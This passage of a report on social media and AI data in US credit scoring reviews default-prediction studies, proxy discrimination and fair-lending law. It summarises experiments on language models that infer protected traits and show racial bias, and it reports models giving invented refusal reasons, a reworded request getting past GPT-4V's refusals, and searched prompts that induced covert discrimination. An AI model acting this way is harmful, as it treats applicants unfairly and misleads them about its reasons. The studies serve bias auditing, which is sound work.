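Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) had people rate how trustworthy borrowers looked. Borrowers who looked more trustworthy had better credit scores, were more likely to get funding and defaulted less often. Netzer and colleagues also collected trustworthiness ratings, but dropped them because the raters disagreed so much. An average over many raters can still be informative, but strangers' impressions of a face may depend on race or sex, so the rating could be another proxy for either.

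### Devices and email addresses

The largest gain over a credit bureau's score comes from data on website visits, not from social media. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before collecting payment. The shop recorded ten facts about each visit, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. About 0.9 per cent of customers with a bureau score defaulted, compared with 5.1 per cent of customers who mistyped their email address.

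The bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3 per cent, the ten facts alone 69.6 per cent, and the two together 73.6 per cent. The table compares this 5.3-point gain over the bureau score with the gain from Prosper's loan descriptions and with two results from German banks that Berg and colleagues cite.

| Loans | Baseline and its AUC | Data added | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosper | Financial and demographic data, 70.7% | Loan descriptions | 1.9 |
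| German furniture shop | Bureau score, 68.3% | Device, email and timing data | 5.3 |
| A large German private bank | Bureau score, 66.6% | The bank's own information | 8.8 |
| 296 German savings banks | Bureau score, 66.5% | The banks' own information | 11.9 |

The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the banks' own information, including account data and income, added more than the furniture shop's data did. Berg and colleagues think that devices and email providers predict default partly because they reflect income. A lender that can already see an applicant's deposits would probably gain less than 5.3 points from knowing the applicant's device and email provider.

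### Language models on old loans

Newer studies use language models instead of word counts. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes training one on loan descriptions from Lending Club, another American lending site. Adding the language model's risk score to a conventional model improved the predictions. Earlier researchers had labelled descriptions by hand for themes such as hardship, morality and religiosity. A language model doesn't need these labels, so it can use religiosity even if no one chose to measure it.

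*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) still uses Prosper's old records because they are the most complete, although Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions. No published study seems to report how much embeddings of applicants' posts or photographs add to US bank or bureau data. A lender that wanted to justify a multimodal score would have to rely on its own tests.

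When Netzer and colleagues' study appeared, American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* reported that US lenders made little use of text analysis. Netzer told the magazine that the ethics and legality of using the data still had to be worked out.

### Applicants who never got a loan

All the studies of repayment are limited to people who received credit, because only they can repay it or default. On Prosper, about 8.5 per cent of the listings that Freedman and Jin studied became loans. The furniture shop used the device and email data to predict default rates, and refused to let customers pay later if their predicted rate was above 10 per cent. The study therefore cannot show how well the data predicts default among the customers the shop refused.

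Selection can even create an association that does not exist among applicants. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a friend's endorsement and 1,000 do not. In each group, half are safe borrowers, who default 10 per cent of the time, and half are risky borrowers, who default 30 per cent of the time. Lenders use unrecorded details to tell safe applicants from risky ones. They fund all the safe applicants, but fund the risky ones only if a friend has endorsed them. Among the funded borrowers, 20 per cent of those with an endorsement default, compared with 10 per cent of those without. A model trained on these loans would give endorsed applicants lower scores, although endorsements are unrelated to risk among applicants.

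Something similar may have happened on Prosper. Among funded borrowers, those with social ties had lower credit grades, which suggests that bidders accepted weaker applicants because of the ties. Freedman and Jin controlled for the grades, but not for everything bidders could see in the text and pictures.

Netzer and colleagues' model recommended funding 21,631 of 103,033 loan requests that had failed to get funding. Those loans were never made, so nobody can check whether they would have been repaid. A lender can address this most directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. This costs money, but without it a lender has little evidence that its score accurately predicts repayment among the people it turns away.

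### Gains that come from race

A gain in accuracy may also come entirely from a protected attribute. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the musician's followers, that 15 per cent of the lender's Black applicants and 10 per cent of its white applicants would default. A feature that revealed only race would have an AUC of 54.1 per cent, 4.1 points better than chance.

The gain over bank data would be much smaller. Suppose the lender's bank data already produces a score with an AUC of 70 per cent, and that the score follows a bell curve and is unrelated to race among people with the same repayment outcome. Adding race would then raise the AUC by only about 0.6 points. If adding photographs raised it by half a point, the whole gain could come from race. With these default rates, race alone could not produce the 1.9-point gain that Netzer and colleagues found for text.

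A lender can look for this with a version of Prince and Schwarcz's check. The lender would add the protected attribute to two test models, one with the social media data and one without, and see whether the model with the data still predicts repayment better.

Berg and colleagues similarly controlled for age, along with region and month, and found that the associations between default and most of the device and email data hardly changed. The association for one premium email provider, whose customers tend to be older and richer, shrank by about a quarter. The data predicted default about equally well for men and women, but the study did not test race or religion.

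The German setting creates another problem for American lenders. Berg and colleagues note that the German bureau may use sex, age and past addresses in its score, and they say US law forbids American bureaus to do this. If the German score already reflects a customer's age, a proxy for age adds little to it, but the same proxy could add more to an American score. The lender might then mistake the improvement for new information about creditworthiness.

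### How people respond to being scored

A feature can also stop predicting repayment once people know that it matters. Prosper initially paid group leaders about $12 for each member who got a loan, which gave them a reason to endorse almost anyone. After Prosper ended the payments in September 2007, the share of loans with both an endorsement and a bid from a group leader fell from 23 per cent in the third quarter to 6 per cent in the fourth. Later group loans had lower default rates. Some borrowers also traded endorsements with friends, which happened in about 16 per cent of the loans with a friend's endorsement.

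In the model by Wei and colleagues, people who know that lenders score their networks avoid friends with lower creditworthiness. This could make scores more or less accurate, because the remaining friends are more alike, which makes each one more informative, but there are fewer of them. People with poor credit may even avoid each other, because a connection between them makes both look worse to a lender.

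In 2019, Netzer and colleagues reasonably doubted that borrowers could easily change how they write, since people choose pronouns and tenses largely without thinking. Now a borrower can have a language model write the whole loan description. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses the Prosper records to simulate how this would affect lending. Years of social media posts are harder to rewrite than a loan description, but they are easy to delete.

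Other signals are expensive to fake. Berg and colleagues point out that a customer would have to buy a new phone or pay for an email account, and that such signals could become more informative if only good borrowers found them worth the cost. These signals would also favour people with money. In either case, a lender could not validate its score once and assume the result still held.

### Whether prediction is enough

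Some critics doubt that a correlation with repayment justifies using social media data. In *The opportunities and challenges of fintech*, Lael Brainard (2016), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that data such as social media usage may lack a "broadly agreed upon or empirically established nexus" with creditworthiness and may correlate with protected characteristics.

The Prosper studies provide some empirical support for using loan descriptions, but broad agreement on this is harder to reach, especially for a word like "god". *Keeping Fintech Fair*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, argues that the risk of discrimination rises as the link between the data and repayment becomes more speculative. It raises particular concern about lenders that check whether an applicant's friends have poor credit histories, because this could harm people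 who live in disadvantaged areas.

Requiring an explanation would not exclude much, though, because explanations are easy to invent. Berg and colleagues suggest that customers with their own name in their email address default less often because they care about their reputation. They base this partly on research showing that companies named after their founders perform better. This may be true, but the furniture data does not test it. Evidence that a feature still improves predictions after controlling for race would be more convincing than a plausible explanation.

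In *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz raise an objection that applies even if the score is accurate: an applicant can agree to share her own data, but her contacts have not agreed to let a lender assess them. They also expect some people to cut off friends with money problems, which would divide people further by wealth. People who value their privacy could refuse to take part, but mainly the wealthy could afford the higher interest rates that might follow. They propose a limited "right to be unnetworked".

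Defenders of these scores could reply that every credit score judges people partly by how others behaved. A conventional score assumes that an applicant will act like past borrowers with similar records. But she can improve her own record by paying her bills, and she can't make her friends pay theirs. Disparate impact law does not address most of the objection to using friends' behavior in credit scores. It offers no remedy to a contact who never applied for a loan, or to a white applicant whose score is lower because his white friends are in debt.

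The strongest argument for using the data is that it may help people without a credit file. Hurley and Adebayo report that supporters expect such scores to reach millions of underserved consumers, and Brainard also acknowledged the possibility. The furniture study provides some evidence for this. It included 15,591 purchases by customers without a bureau score. On purchases not used to build the model, the device and email data had an AUC of about 68 per cent for these customers, much the same as for everyone else. Netzer and colleagues found that text improved predictions most for borrowers with low credit grades.

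This evidence is limited because the furniture shop had already used another bureau to screen out customers with fraudulent details or clearly negative records. Berg and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result applies in developing countries. An American without a credit file may still have a bank account, in which case the useful comparison is with a score based on that account.

The argument supports using social media data only for applicants whom the lender could not otherwise assess, not for someone with twenty years of repayments on file. A lender could ask only applicants without a credit file for this data, and use it only to approve people it would otherwise refuse. A plaintiff could propose this as a less discriminatory alternative, since it would keep much of the benefit and no one would be refused a loan because of the data.

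## Experiments on how models infer race, sex and religion and act on them

Researchers study proxy capacity and proxy use with different experiments. To measure capacity, or how much a profile reveals, they ask a model to guess attributes that the researchers already know. They test use by giving a model two applications that differ in one cue, such as the applicant's name, and checking whether its decision changes.

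### What Facebook Likes reveal

The best-known inference experiment used only Facebook Likes, which people click to endorse a musician, a restaurant or a brand. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed each row into 100 numbers (an early kind of learned representation), and fitted a simple statistical model to predict each attribute from those numbers.

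The predictions had an AUC of 0.95 for telling Black users from white users, 0.93 for sex, and 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims. The researchers took sex and religion from users' profiles and labelled race by eye from the profile pictures of 7,000 users.

The AUC of 0.95 for race means that if someone picks one Black user and one white user at random, the model ranks the two correctly 95 per cent of the time. The article describes this as correct classification in 95 per cent of cases, which is easy to misread as the share of individuals labelled correctly. If the predictions follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, a single cutoff can label about 88 per cent of each group correctly. The hypothetical lender would then label 1,755 of the 2,000 Black applicants as Black, along with about 980 of the 8,000 white applicants.

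That is still a balanced error rate of only 0.12 for race, and the same assumption gives a rate of about 0.26 for religion. The rate for race is far below 0.4325, the threshold at which a four-fifths violation becomes possible under Feldman and colleagues' theorem if a lender approves 54 per cent of Black applicants.

Few of the Likes that helped predict a protected attribute had an obvious link to it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were only moderately informative. A lender that deleted every page with an obvious link to a protected attribute would therefore lose little of the information that predicts it.

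### What friends reveal

Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's position in the Facebook friendship network predicted their sexual orientation. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) accurately inferred students' attributes, such as their year of study, from the network around them, even when only a fifth of users had disclosed the attribute. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* lists several more studies that recovered sensitive attributes from social links or group membership.

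Suppose 60 per cent of the friends of a lender's Black applicants are Black, compared with 10 per cent of the friends of its white applicants. A program that checks ten friends of each applicant, and labels the applicant Black if at least four of them are, will label about 95 per cent of Black applicants correctly and mislabel about 1 per cent of white applicants. This calculation treats the ten friends as independent. Real friends often come from the same school or town, so the true accuracy would be lower. The lender doesn't need a record of the friends' race either, because the friends' Likes and photographs may reveal it.

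### Posts and photographs

Kosinski and colleagues had to train their model on people whose race or sex they knew, but a general-purpose language model needs no such training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including sex, age, relationship status and income. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 85.5 per cent. It placed one commenter in Melbourne because they had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers use there.

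Three of the same researchers extended the test to pictures. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used photographs posted on Reddit, mostly of rooms and objects. Fewer than a tenth of the answers came from images that showed any part of a person. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was right 77.6 per cent of the time.

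| Attribute | Posts, GPT-4 | Photographs, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Relationship or marital status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

Income was the hardest of the four attributes in the table to infer, and the only one a lender would openly want. ECOA protects the other three. The comparison is rough, because guessing one of several income bands is harder than guessing between two sexes, but it does not support a lender's hope of learning about applicants' finances from their posts.

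These percentages overstate how much an average profile reveals. In both studies the researchers wrote the reference answers themselves by reading the posts or inspecting the pictures, and they recorded an attribute only if they could infer it. Staab and colleagues recorded sex for 311 of their 520 users, so their experiment provides little evidence about the other 209, whose comments didn't give human readers enough clues.

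In another respect the figures are probably too low for current systems, because accuracy rose with general ability in both studies (for posts, from 51 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66 per cent for the largest), and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. Later work also combines more evidence about each person, and these combinations are complex proxies in practice. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that inferred an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) has models compare a person's photographs with one another, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes detailed profiles that build up across several images, even if no single image is revealing.

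Redacting the text is a weak remedy. Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove every place name it could detect, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86 to 55 per cent, because the text still contained slang and references to local habits.

Neither study tested race. Tömekçe and colleagues left it out on ethical grounds. That is understandable, but it means their study can't show whether a lender's model could infer it. The best evidence on whether models can infer race from images comes from medicine.

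### Race where experts see no cue

In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and scans, in which radiologists see no reliable indication of race. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone, for example, had an AUC of 0.55. The models still worked on badly degraded images, and the researchers could not establish which features the models relied on. These results give a compliance officer good reason not to approve a photograph for use in a credit score just because they see no sign of race in it.

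The experiment shows only that an image can contain information about race that experts cannot find. Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to check whether photographs reveal race. These models learned from X-rays with race labels, whereas a credit model would use social media photographs without such labels.

### The matched-pair method

None of these experiments involved a decision about anyone. To test decisions, researchers adapted a method that economists use on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method works even better on models, because a researcher can repeatedly submit versions of the same application without earlier ones affecting the model's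 response.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the hypothetical lender runs 1,000 applications through its model twice, once with a white applicant's photograph and once with a Black applicant's, and the model approves 700 of the first set and 680 of the second. In two separate groups of 1,000 people, a gap of 2 points would give a *z* of about 1, which chance could easily produce. In a matched test most pairs get the same answer, and only the disagreements matter. If the model approves 25 applications only with the white face and 5 only with the Black face, then by McNemar's test, the usual one for paired decisions,

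*z* = (25 − 5)/√(25 + 5) = 3.7

which chance would very rarely produce.

A matched-pair test measures something narrower than disparate impact. Both versions of an application list the same income and debts, so the test leaves out any racial gap that comes from those. A model could give both versions in every pair the same answer and still refuse Black applicants far more often than white applicants. If the answers differ, the lender cannot attribute the difference to the applicants' finances. That result is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, although it is still hard to prove that anyone intended it.

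### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the applicant's stated race with a name or city that signaled it.

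| Signal of race in the prompt | Approval rate for Black applicants compared with white | Interest rate for Black applicants compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with a large or small Black population | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

Stating that an applicant was Black had about the same effect on approval as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The average effect across the models for which the team could estimate one was equivalent to about 52 points of credit score. GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approval rates was wider for applicants with lower credit scores, at 13.3 percentage points for those one standard deviation below average. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, from the Philadelphia Fed, finds unexplained gaps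 of 1 to 2 percentage points in real lenders' refusal rates and attributes at least part of them to risk factors missing from the data.

The four-fifths rule would have missed the model's demonstrable bias against Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo approved 91 per cent of the applications in the main experiment, which implies about 95 per cent of the white versions and 87 per cent of the Black ones. The adverse impact ratio is 0.91, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, because the model approved nearly all applications from both groups.

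Bowen and colleagues tested whether risk could justify the higher interest rates, using a separate set of 1,000 loans with repayment records. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates helped to predict which borrowers fell behind. When race was included, it suggested higher rates for Black borrowers, even after the researchers accounted for credit quality, although Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. That would make a business necessity defence difficult, but the evidence is limited. Slides from the same project, by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), report a difference in delinquency of 1.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, so a real difference of several points is possible. The sample also contained only loans that lenders had approved.

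The team found no significant effect of sex. Seventy-year-old applicants did slightly worse than thirty-year-olds, with approval rates 1.6 points lower.

Results varied by model. All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could hardly differ by race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that one model, Command R, offered Black applicants better rates than identical white applicants when the prompt contained little information besides race. Gaps were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial information. Models apparently give more weight to race when they have little other information, which is a problem for scores aimed at people with thin credit files.

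### Neighbourhoods, and the reasons for refusal

A newer experiment varied the racial make-up of the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small open models twice, the second time replacing the area's details with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. Averaged over five states and the three groups, the models refused the original version more often, by 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of that model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral.

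The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 per cent of the original versions and 34.0 per cent of the others. The ratio of the approval rates was 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold.

The prompt stated the minority share of the local population as a percentage, so the proxy was obvious. Local income could also differ by up to 10 per cent between the two versions. The prompts included no credit score, which may have made the models rely more on the other information.

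Mistral showed almost no gap in refusals but did show one in its explanations. Among applications from Hispanic areas in New York that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the white-area versions. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history. An adverse action notice based on such output would give the applicant a useless or invented reason, and comparing approval rates alone would not reveal the problem.

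### Asking the model to be fair

Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment, adding the instruction to "use no bias" before each question. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60 per cent, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the gap in rates.

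Agarwal and colleagues had much less success. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved Llama 3.1's gap, from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but slightly widened Qwen's. Asking Llama 3.1 to act as a fair lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1 points. Telling Qwen to comply with ECOA raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, and Qwen also began to give "other" as a reason more often for minority areas in every state and group. The prompt format was not native to most of the models, so the instructions may work better than these figures suggest.

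A lender could not rely on either result without testing its own model and wording. Asking for fairness in the prompt is also impossible for much of what this kind of lender would build. The hypothetical lender's score, for example, has no prompt.

### Names that change nothing

Some models pass the matched-pair test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with Black- or white-associated names. The model approved 27.1 per cent of applications with Black-associated names and 27.3 per cent of those with white-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, a split consistent with chance.

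The information was still in the model, though. Tripathy and Buckmann compared the numbers inside the model for the two versions of each application. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then shrank almost to nothing in the last. They then added a multiple of that difference to the middle layers as the model processed applications with white names. With the largest multiple, the model refused nearly all of the 32 applications it had previously approved. Subtracting the difference for refused applications with Black names changed few decisions.

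This does not prove that Gemma discriminates. The difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the model's internal numbers, and the highest setting multiplied it by 40, which never happens in normal use. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier may have changed the model's internal numbers less. The effect also went in the opposite direction in Qwen 2.5.

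A small change could lead the model to use the information. The researchers had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for applicants with Black names without mentioning race. In the most effective of four runs, Gemma approved 10.0 per cent of those applicants and 37.6 per cent of applicants with white names. Another run produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points. A lender might write such an instruction by accident, for instance by asking for applicants who resemble its past customers. A clean result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and a lender that changes the instructions or retrains the model needs to test again.

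### Dialect and faces

A social media profile reveals more than a name does, partly because it shows how a person writes. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed five language models short texts in African American English and standard American English, in some cases with the same meaning, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.1 per cent for speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for the first group and 22.8 per cent for the second.

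Safety training had made what the models wrote about Black people more favourable when race was explicit, but it had not removed the effect of dialect. A developer who tests a model only with stated race or names could therefore miss a bias that dialect in ordinary posts would trigger. Hofmann and colleagues did not test lending decisions, but a credit model that reads social media posts would receive text written in dialect.

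To test how models respond to photographs, researchers can generate images of the same scene with a different person in each. Howard, Fraser and colleagues collected more than 57 million responses from vision-language models to such images in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024). The perceived race, sex and build of the person affected how often the models used words associated with competence and how they rated people numerically. Rating a stranger's abilities from a picture is comparable to judging creditworthiness. The most important test for a multimodal score would give a vision-language model matched loan applications that differ only in the applicant's face, but no published experiment seems to have done this.

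### Limits of the evidence

A model doesn't always act on traits it can infer, as Gemma's identical treatment of Black and white names shows. So GPT-4's success at guessing sex from Reddit comments is no evidence that a credit score built on similar comments treats women differently.

Matched pairs can show that a cue changed a decision, but the cue may signal more than race. A name can suggest social class. A city's name may signal its economic conditions as well as its racial makeup, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. Two faces may differ in apparent age, expression and lighting, and dialect can be hard to separate from formality. Part of this objection hardly matters to a plaintiff. If a lender's model lowers scores for names common among Black Americans because it associates those names with poverty, Black applicants are still disadvantaged. The lender would have to show that the association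 predicts default among applicants whose income it already knows.

Changing a single cue can also understate discrimination. If a researcher changes the name on a profile but not the friends, posts and photographs, most of the information about race stays the same. Replacing the whole profile could have a much larger effect, but the two versions would then differ in so many ways that the researcher couldn't tell which differences mattered.

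Refusals can also lead a tester to badly underestimate what a model can infer. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V directly, it declined 54.5 per cent of requests and its accuracy was 20.6 per cent. After they reworded the request, it declined 1.2 per cent and its accuracy rose to 76 per cent.

In a lending test, a model can decline to answer more often for applicants of one race than another. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt from Bowen and colleagues about a white applicant but only 74 per cent of those about a Black applicant. Suppose a model approves 90 per cent of white applicants and, when it answers, 80 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. If it fails to answer for 26 per cent of Black applicants and the lender counts no answer as a rejection, the Black approval rate falls to 59 per cent and the ratio to 0.66. Most of the disparity would then come from unanswered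 prompts, caused by safety training meant to prevent discrimination.

All these results also go out of date quickly. Bowen and colleagues ran their main experiments in April 2024, on models that developers have since replaced several times. Agarwal and colleagues published in November 2026 but used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer models are presumably better at inferring attributes, since accuracy has risen with general ability. Whether they act on those attributes is harder to predict, because Claude 3 Opus had a wider approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, while the larger Llama 3 model had none.

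Few lenders would let a chatbot decide on mortgages, and Bowen and colleagues say they do not expect it. A prompted chatbot draws on associations from its general training, whereas a credit score trained on repayment records learns what predicted default among past borrowers. The score could even favor a group that the chatbot disadvantages. The chatbot experiments therefore give little idea of how large the effect would be in a lender's score. They are most useful for demonstrating a test that lenders could run on their own scores.

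### How little is known about religion

There is hardly any evidence of either kind for religion. The figure from Kosinski and colleagues compares only Christians with Muslims, among users who had stated their religion on Facebook, and 90 per cent of them were Christian. If those proportions held among applicants, a cutoff that misclassified 26 per cent of each group would be right about only a quarter or so of the people it labelled Muslim, because most of them would be Christians. The study has no figures for Sikhs, Jews, Hindus or people without a religion. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* mentions another study that predicted religion from search queries, using models trained on Likes. The newer tests on Reddit posts and photographs did not include religion.

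None of the lending experiments described here varied religion. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) found that GPT-3 completed a sentence about two Muslims with something violent in 66 of 100 attempts. This association is disturbing, but the study tested an old model and did not ask it to make any decisions.

One reason for the gap is that American mortgage records include applicants' race, sex and age but not their religion, so researchers have no data on religion to start from. Names don't work well for testing religion, because a name common among Muslims usually suggests a national origin too. Posts would work better, since a researcher could take the same profile and change only whether the writer mentions breaking a fast at Ramadan, giving something up for Lent or dieting. This test would be easy to run on any model that reads text, and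 a lender that plans to use posts has no good reason to skip it.

### Whether a language model can be fair at all

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy the strict definitions of fairness that computer scientists developed for simpler systems. Much of their argument depends on the model having no fixed purpose, so it gives less support to a lender who uses a model specifically for credit scoring and says that nobody can expect a fair score from it.

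One definition of fairness requires similar outcomes for different groups. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear which outcomes and groups of users to compare, since the same model writes poems, answers medical questions and screens job applicants. A model that only scores loan applications has a defined population and outcome, so comparing its approval rates by race makes sense, though the rates may be difficult to measure in practice.

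Another definition requires that a model's representation contain no information about the protected attribute. One objection is that a general-purpose model needs this information for some tasks, such as translating gendered languages or advising on pregnancy. This objection also fails for a credit score, which has no legitimate need for an applicant's religion. However, removing the information without losing much else is a difficult experimental problem.

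Two other parts of the argument still hold. An attribute cannot be hidden from a model when all the model's text carries signs of it, and the inference experiments show that this is true of social media posts whatever the model's task. A system can also be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose a lender has one check on text and another on photographs, and each passes half of the applicants of each race. Among white applicants the same people pass both checks, while among Black applicants the two results are independent. If the lender requires applicants to pass both, it approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 25 per cent of Black applicants. A lender that uses several kinds of data would therefore have to test the combined score, even if its suppliers had certified every component.

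Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that when default rates differ between groups, even a model with one task cannot produce an imperfect score whose refusals are equally reliable for both groups and which also makes each kind of mistake equally often in both. The table assumes, as before, that 15 per cent of the lender's Black applicants and 10 per cent of its white applicants would default. It also assumes that, in both groups, the lender refuses 60 per cent of those who would default, and that 30 per cent of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

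| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 800 |
| Refused | 600 | 1,600 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 180 | 480 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 420 of 1,700 (25%) | 1,120 of 7,200 (16%) |

A refusal is an equally reliable sign for both races that an applicant would not have repaid, but Black applicants who would have repaid are about 1.6 times as likely to be refused. Changing the cutoff for one race could equalise the refusal rates among applicants who would have repaid, but refusals would no longer be equally reliable, and setting cutoffs by race would be disparate treatment.

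Under disparate impact law, the search for a less discriminatory alternative compares only available models, so a score does not have to meet either standard perfectly. A lender that passed over a fairer model therefore cannot defend its choice by arguing that a perfectly fair one is impossible.

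## Testing for disparities when race, sex and religion are not recorded

An adverse impact ratio compares the approval rates of two groups, so calculating it requires knowing each applicant's group. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market don't have this information, because federal law generally bars them from asking for it. They have to estimate group membership, and errors in the estimates can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

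### What lenders may ask

Regulation B generally bars a lender from asking about the sex, race, colour, national origin or religion of an applicant or "any other person" (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). This would also stop the hypothetical lender from asking about the race of an applicant's friends. The ban does not mention photographs, which can reveal much of the same information without the lender having to ask. Lenders may ask for an applicant's age, but usually not for the marital status of someone applying alone for unsecured credit.

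Mortgages are the main exception. When someone applies to buy or refinance their main home, the lender must request their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, but not their religion. The applicant may refuse, but the lender must then record ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from the person's appearance or surname, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*.

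Any lender may also ask these questions, including the one about religion, to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they need not answer. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are privileged, and neither a regulator nor an applicant can use them to prove a violation of ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* limits the privilege to tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants or a set of fictitious applications. It does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files, such as one that estimates race from names and addresses. The privilege also does not apply to suits filed solely under state law, which now provides the most secure basis for disparate impact claims over credit cards and personal loans.

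The 2026 rule makes the self-test exception less certain. A self-test must be designed to check compliance with ECOA or Regulation B. If neither contains an effects test, a survey meant only to measure disparate impact arguably no longer qualifies, and asking the questions could be unlawful. A lender could respond that an unexplained disparity may also indicate disparate treatment, which ECOA still forbids. A state could remove the doubt by requiring lenders to collect the data, because Regulation B lets them collect information that a state regulation or enforcement order requires.

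More demographic data is expected on small-business loans. The CFPB's *Unofficial Redline of the Small Business Lending Reconsideration Final Rule* (2026) sets out the amendments of May 2026, under which a lender that made at least 1,000 small-business loans in each of the two previous years must request the ethnicity, race and sex of a small business's principal owners. The 2023 version set the threshold at 100 loans. The amendments also lowered the revenue limit for a small business from $5 million to $1 million.

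Lenders must begin collecting the small business lending data on 1 January 2028 and file their first reports by June 2029, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Staff who make credit decisions generally may not see applicants' demographic answers. The CFPB dropped interest rates and reasons for refusal from the required data, so the reports will show differences in approvals but not in prices. The CFPB acknowledged that the changes may leave less data for fair lending enforcement, according to the federal audit office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (GAO, 2026). The rule does not cover religion or any consumer loan.

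### Estimating race from names and addresses

The usual substitute for asking is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. The CFPB relied on it in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. BISG combines census figures on the race of people with a given surname with figures on where people of each race live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

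*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / [the sum of the same product over all races]

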